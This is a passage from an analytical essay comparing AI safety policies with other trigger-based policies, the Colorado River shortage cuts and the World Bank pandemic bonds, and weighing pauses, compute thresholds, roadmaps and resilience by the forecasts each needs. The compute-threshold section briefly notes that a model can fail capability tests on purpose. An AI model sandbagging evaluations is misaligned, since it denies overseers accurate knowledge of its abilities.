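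The first cuts would come when the lake fell to 1,075 feet above sea level, with larger ones at 1,050 and 1,025 feet (Water Education Foundation, 2020). Arizona and Nevada would together give up 333,000 acre-feet a year at the first level and 500,000 at the third. (An acre-foot of water covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) California, which has the largest share and the senior legal claim, would give up nothing. The states did not have to agree on when a shortage would come. The rule did include a short forecast, because the Bureau bases each year's cuts on the level it projects in August for the following 1 January.

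The trigger did not fire for more than a decade, partly because the guidelines encouraged users to store unused water in the lake. In late 2020 the Bureau reviewed the guidelines and concluded that they had mostly worked. The Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds* reported that they had so far prevented a shortage declaration.

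The Bureau declared the first shortage in August 2021, and the promised cuts took effect. In 2022 Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet, about 18 per cent of its share, and farmers in the centre of the state bore much of the loss. Nevada gave up 21,000 acre-feet and Mexico 80,000. These figures include extra cuts that the users had agreed to after 2007, once they saw that the original ones might not be enough.

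But the cuts in the 2007 guidelines were too small. In a typical year, users and evaporation took about 1.2 million acre-feet more from Lake Mead than flowed in. The first cut covered about 28 per cent of that gap, and the third and largest only about 42 per cent. The lake fell by about 27 feet in the year to July 2022. In June 2022, the head of the Bureau told Congress that users would need to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in 2023, at least four times the largest cut.

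One reason was a bad forecast. In 2007 the planners had modelled the future mainly by replaying the river's flows from 1906 to 2005, which averaged about 15 million acre-feet a year. From 2000 to 2021 the average was closer to 12 million. The other reason was political. The Bureau had to weigh the frequency of cuts against their size, and states that depended on the water had little reason to volunteer for large ones. The trigger let the planners postpone the argument about when a drought would worsen, but they still had to choose the size of the response in advance, which required forecasting how bad the drought would be.

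The measurement could also be adjusted somewhat. In 2022 the government kept water upstream in Lake Powell to protect its dam, but counted that water as if it had reached Lake Mead when it set the cuts for 2023. This put Lake Mead's calculated level just above 1,045 feet, the level at which California would have had to contribute water under a 2019 agreement. The adjustment was reasonable, since users had not caused the water to be held back. But it meant that even a lake's official level could depend partly on accounting decisions when water cuts were at stake.

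The states missed an August 2022 deadline for deeper savings. In May 2023, after a snowy winter eased the crisis, Arizona, California and Nevada offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with federal money paying for most of it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Supplement to the 2007 Colorado River Interim Guidelines* (2024) then revised the rules to deal with the risk of continued low flows.

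### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Money can take months to arrive after an epidemic begins, because donors have to be persuaded to give. In 2017 the World Bank tried to solve this by issuing $320 million of bonds. Investors received interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. Together with similar insurance contracts, the bonds could pay up to $195.84 million for a coronavirus outbreak. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, according to the World Bank (2020).

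According to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, a payout required an outbreak to last at least 12 weeks and cause more than 20 deaths in a second country. Cases also had to be growing exponentially in the countries where the Bank lends, and the riskier class of bonds required 250 deaths in total. The second-country rule had already prevented a payout for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, which killed more than 2,000 people, nearly all of them in one country. The trigger relied in part on the designers' forecast that a serious epidemic would cross borders.

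The World Bank dated the start of the Covid-19 outbreak to 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. On 9 April AIR Worldwide, an independent company that calculated whether the conditions had been met, found that cases in eligible countries were not growing fast enough. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* reported this finding when global deaths had passed 100,000. A week later, the company used newer figures and found that the outbreak qualified. The insurance contracts paid out $63 million in April, and the bonds paid the rest in mid-May, four and a half months after the official start.

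Disaster-aid specialists criticised the delay, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The World Bank could reply that the pandemic had barely reached the countries it was trying to help. The outbreak met the last condition on 31 March, according to Devex's *A 'hunger pandemic,' ODA levels in flux*. At that point, the poorest countries had only 4,653 confirmed cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world's total.

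By 24 April, however, those countries had 35,195 cases, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). Cases had risen more than sevenfold in 24 days, doubling about every eight days, although some of the increase probably came from wider testing. At that pace, an epidemic could grow roughly a thousandfold during a 12-week waiting period. The trigger also relied on reported cases, so a country that tested few people would look safer than it was.

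The payout was also small. The Bank divided it among 64 countries, which received an average of about $3 million each. The total was about an eighth of 1 per cent of the $160 billion that the World Bank Group had said it might provide in its wider response.

### What AI commitments have in common with these cases

| Case | What the trigger measures | How fast it moves | Who can block the response | What is arranged beforehand |
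|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thames defences | Sea level and barrier closures | Millimetres a year, though closures are erratic | Ministers, planning authorities and owners of the walls | The required heights, but not all the money |
| Lake Mead | The lake's projected level | Usually several feet a year | No single state, once the federal government sets the level of cuts | The size of the cuts and who bears them |
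| Pandemic bonds | Reported cases and deaths | Can double within days | Nobody, once the independent company has ruled | The money |
| Most AI commitments | Test scores that stand in for a dangerous ability | Often doubles within months, and can jump | The developer | Sometimes the safeguard |

AI commitments rely on the least direct measurements of the four, but the Colorado guidelines show that even very accurate measurement doesn't guarantee an adequate response. An AI developer can likewise detect a dangerous model in time, but its framework may require safeguards that are too weak because the people who chose them years earlier expected a less capable model or a less determined attacker.

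AI capability grows faster than the river rises but more slowly than the epidemic spreads. If capability doubles every four months, it grows only about 1.6-fold in 12 weeks, so waiting that long for better evidence would do much less harm than it did with the pandemic bonds. The larger problem for AI is how long some safeguards take to build. The Environment Agency can plan for a 30-year lead time because the sea rises so slowly. The strongest AI security might take four years to build, and at that doubling rate capability would grow more than 4,000-fold in the meantime.

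The pandemic bonds gave the most protection against anyone blocking the response, because rulings by an outside company, AIR Worldwide, bound both the World Bank and the investors. AIR Worldwide could rule on the bonds because the conditions were numerical and it only had to apply them. But the strict numbers also caused the delay. Investors who stand to lose money have good reason to ask for exact conditions that are hard to meet, and so does an AI developer that stands to lose months of work. An outside body ruling on an AI trigger could not simply apply numbers, because the tests are too ambiguous.

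AI developers also have more freedom to revise their own rules. The Environment Agency brought its deadlines forward when it forecast worse conditions, while Anthropic loosened several requirements as its models approached them. The difference may be due more to timing than to the organisations themselves. The agency's new deadlines were still at least 17 years away, so it could tighten them without paying for the work immediately.

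Investors in the bonds had handed over their money in 2017, so nobody had to raise new money during the emergency. Anthropic came closest to this when it prepared its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 would need them. A developer can't make the sacrifices of a pause in advance, because it loses revenue and its lead over rivals only once the pause begins. It could, however, deposit money with an outside body and forfeit it if it kept going after the trigger fired. The deposit would have to be large enough that losing it would be worse for the developer than pausing. None of the main frameworks appears to include such a deposit.

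## Do the alternatives need fewer forecasts?

If-then commitments may need several forecasts, but they could still be the best policy for people who disagree about timelines if the alternatives need more. The main alternatives are an immediate pause, rules based on computing power, public roadmaps, and measures that limit the damage AI can do.

### An immediate pause

Some campaigners say an immediate pause makes sense on any timeline. The proposal does not depend on how capable the latest model is, so nobody has to revise it when forecasts change. They think people spend too much time debating timelines, because the risk has been too high and too close for years.

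"Too close" is still a date forecast, though a rough one. Suppose a three-year pause would lose 40 units of benefit through delay, but would avert 100 units of harm if the danger would otherwise arrive in that time, because researchers would use the three years to find a remedy. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of the danger arriving in that time is above 40 per cent. If the harm is 10,000 units, because it includes human extinction, a chance above 0.4 per cent is enough. A pause is therefore worthwhile across a wide range of timelines mainly for people who already expect enormous harm. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who put the risk of extinction at 0.12 per cent by 2100, might reject a pause even if the harm were 10,000 units.

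Advocates of a pause reply that a society that stops five years early loses only five years of benefits, while one that stops a month late may never get to correct its mistake. This is a good reason to err on the early side, but it doesn't determine when to start. The same argument would have supported a pause in 2015, when researchers had no systems resembling the ones they now worry about and could have learned little by stopping. To explain why 2026 is a better time, an advocate has to claim that the danger is nearer now. That requires one rough judgement, which is much less than a developer needs to set a trigger.

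Some of the harm from stopping early is also permanent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient who dies during a pause can't benefit from cures developed after it ends. This loss is far smaller than extinction, but estimating its size requires another forecast, of when the cures would arrive.

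An advocate of a pause must also predict how long it has to last. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

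Both men think danger could come soon. They disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe and how much depends on a deal with China. If negotiations failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The United States would then have to keep forecasting how fast China was advancing.

A permanent ban avoids the question of how long to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Like an if-then commitment, the bill could appeal to people who think such systems will never exist. But officials would have to recognise which training runs might produce such a system and stop them before they finished, so the ban also needs a threshold and a safety margin.

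Amodei prefers a short wait after each large advance. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that, under his proposal, a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build its successor for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The rule works whenever the advance comes, so nobody has to forecast the date. However, the length of the wait depends on how long evaluators need to find a serious problem, and Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the one its chief executive recommends for the law.

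### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (basic calculations). California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's now-revoked 2023 executive order.

Compute is much easier to measure than a dangerous ability, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will pass 10^26 operations in about 145 days. A compute threshold doesn't depend on tests, which can be ambiguous and which a model can fail on purpose. It also needs no date forecast, because it applies whenever someone trains a model that exceeds it.

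But a compute threshold is useful only if compute tracks danger, and assuming that it does is a threat forecast. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, evidently because its drafters thought these could be dangerous with much less compute.

Better training methods weaken the link between compute and danger. In 2024, researchers at Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using 10^25 operations in about 27 months, or in 17 to 47 months across the range. A regulator who wanted the compute threshold to represent the same level of danger would have to keep lowering it, and would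 need to forecast the rate of improvement to decide how quickly.

Meanwhile, developers have been spending more on training, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold can also miss efficient models that are just as capable as those it covers.

Reasoning models have made training compute an even poorer guide to capability. Epoch estimates that training a model to reason can be worth a tenfold increase in compute, so on some tests a reasoning model trained with 10^25 operations could match an ordinary one trained with 10^26. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute while answering, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had built it from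 a model trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. Epoch also thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. A poor forecast then does less damage, because a harmless model above the compute threshold only faces some extra tests, though a dangerous model below it might still escape attention. EU law lets the European Commission designate individual models below the threshold and change the threshold itself, and SB 53 requires California to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. These provisions let legislators avoid a long-range rate forecast, if officials notice changes in time.

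A compute threshold has to be more accurate if it limits what developers may build. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. They also wanted to restrict research into more efficient methods, because such methods would make the limit less effective. According to Diario TI, Amodei would instead block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. A qualified government agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values. His approach targets the danger more directly, but the agency would have to rely on tests that are often ambiguous.

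### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Since dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic has relied largely on its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a goal. The blogger thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

A roadmap has no trigger, so nobody has to predict how far a model is from one. But Anthropic wants its goals to be achievable, so it has to predict what its staff can finish and when. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes some of these predictions. The company was "highly confident" that it would complete a report on how long to keep customers' data, and finished it three days early. It had only "moderate confidence" in its plan for finding jailbreaks, which it also completed ahead of schedule.

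Security was harder to predict. Anthropic wanted to run a small test of how its researchers could work on networks cut off from the outside world. In May it postponed an early analysis of the costs from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more basic security. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed" (Anthropic 2026, list of updates). By October it had built prototypes, though without focusing on physical security, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. Its view of what was feasible had apparently changed in about five months.

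So in May, Anthropic was comparing how long a safeguard would take with how soon powerful AI might arrive. The comparison is more explicit in its current roadmap. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the target for its broadest security goal is 1 July 2027, and in November the company declared that it had already met its threshold for automated AI research. A roadmap depends on date forecasts more than an if-then commitment does, because it has no clause requiring a pause if the capability arrives before the safeguards.

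A company's forecasts are easier to check when it publishes dates, but GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI suggests that the company could also promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals. A developer could keep that promise without predicting how long the research will take, although it would still have to decide which research to fund.

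The Risk Reports also require a forecast of how fast capabilities will improve. Each one describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may not appear for six months, so the latest description could be seven months old. If capability doubles every four months, it would more than triple in that time. Anthropic's separate analyses of significantly more capable models fill part of this gap.

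Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tried to predict which tests and safeguards much more capable models would need. In the current version, Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety when the time comes. This is sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. People with different timelines could all endorse the recommendation and then disagree about the arguments made under it.

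### Exposure and resilience

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argued in *The Black Swan* (2007) that people can't reliably estimate the probability of such events but often know what they stand to lose. He advised them to base decisions on the size of the possible loss. A hospital that can't predict the next flood can still move its generator out of the basement. Similarly, OpenAI could have sealed off its cyber evaluations without predicting what its agents would do.

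In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and colleagues applied this reasoning to ruin, meaning harm so great that recovery is impossible. Small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. Suppose each release of a powerful AI model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of irreversible catastrophe. After 1,000 releases, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 37 per cent. Someone who accepts this reasoning would want to remove even a risk that seemed remote, and would not need to know which release might cause the catastrophe.

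But people still have to decide which activities could cause ruin. Taleb and his colleagues thought genetically modified crops could, because harm might spread through whole ecosystems, while they saw nuclear power as a more local danger. Many biologists reject their view of the crops. People who agree that ruin must always be avoided could likewise disagree about whether AI could cause it. If every imaginable route to ruin counted, the rule would forbid both developing AI, in case people lost control of it, and pausing, in case an authoritarian state built it first.

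In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor seek policies that would make society more resilient and make sense under a wide range of futures. But they acknowledge that some of their measures would help only if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their approach doesn't require predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive, although it assumes that defences can keep pace with attackers.

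Governments also have to choose which defences to strengthen. Suppose a government can afford to protect hospitals from hackers or to monitor sewage for new viruses, but not both. If the two projects cost the same and would prevent equally large losses, the government can't choose between them by looking only at exposure. It needs some idea of which disaster is more likely.

### The policies compared

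Every policy considered here needs a threat forecast. Compute thresholds and exposure limits depend least on dates, and roadmaps depend on them most. An immediate pause needs only a rough date, but people have to agree on a much greater potential harm to support it than to support an if-then commitment, because they have to accept the burden before anyone has shown that the danger exists.

| Policy | Date forecast | Rate forecast | Threat forecast |
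|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | Only for slow safeguards, because work on them must begin before the trigger fires | Yes, to set the safety margin and test dates, though a firm pause clause reduces the need | Yes, to choose the dangers, thresholds and safeguards |
| Immediate pause | A rough one, to explain why the pause should start now | Mainly for rivals, because their progress limits how long a country can pause alone | Yes, because the harm must be large enough to justify stopping before there is proof |
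| Compute threshold | No, because it applies whenever someone trains a large enough model | Yes, because better methods let developers do more with less compute | Yes, because it assumes that compute tracks danger |
| Roadmap with Risk Reports | Yes, to judge whether the goals will be met before the capability arrives | Yes, because each report has to stay useful for months | Yes, to choose the goals and weigh risks against benefits |
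| Exposure limits | No, because the possible loss is the same whenever the event comes | Little, unless the limits take a long time to put in place | Yes, to decide which losses are possible and which would be ruinous |
| Resilience | Little, because many defences are useful already | Yes, because defences have to keep up with attackers | Yes, to choose which defences to strengthen |
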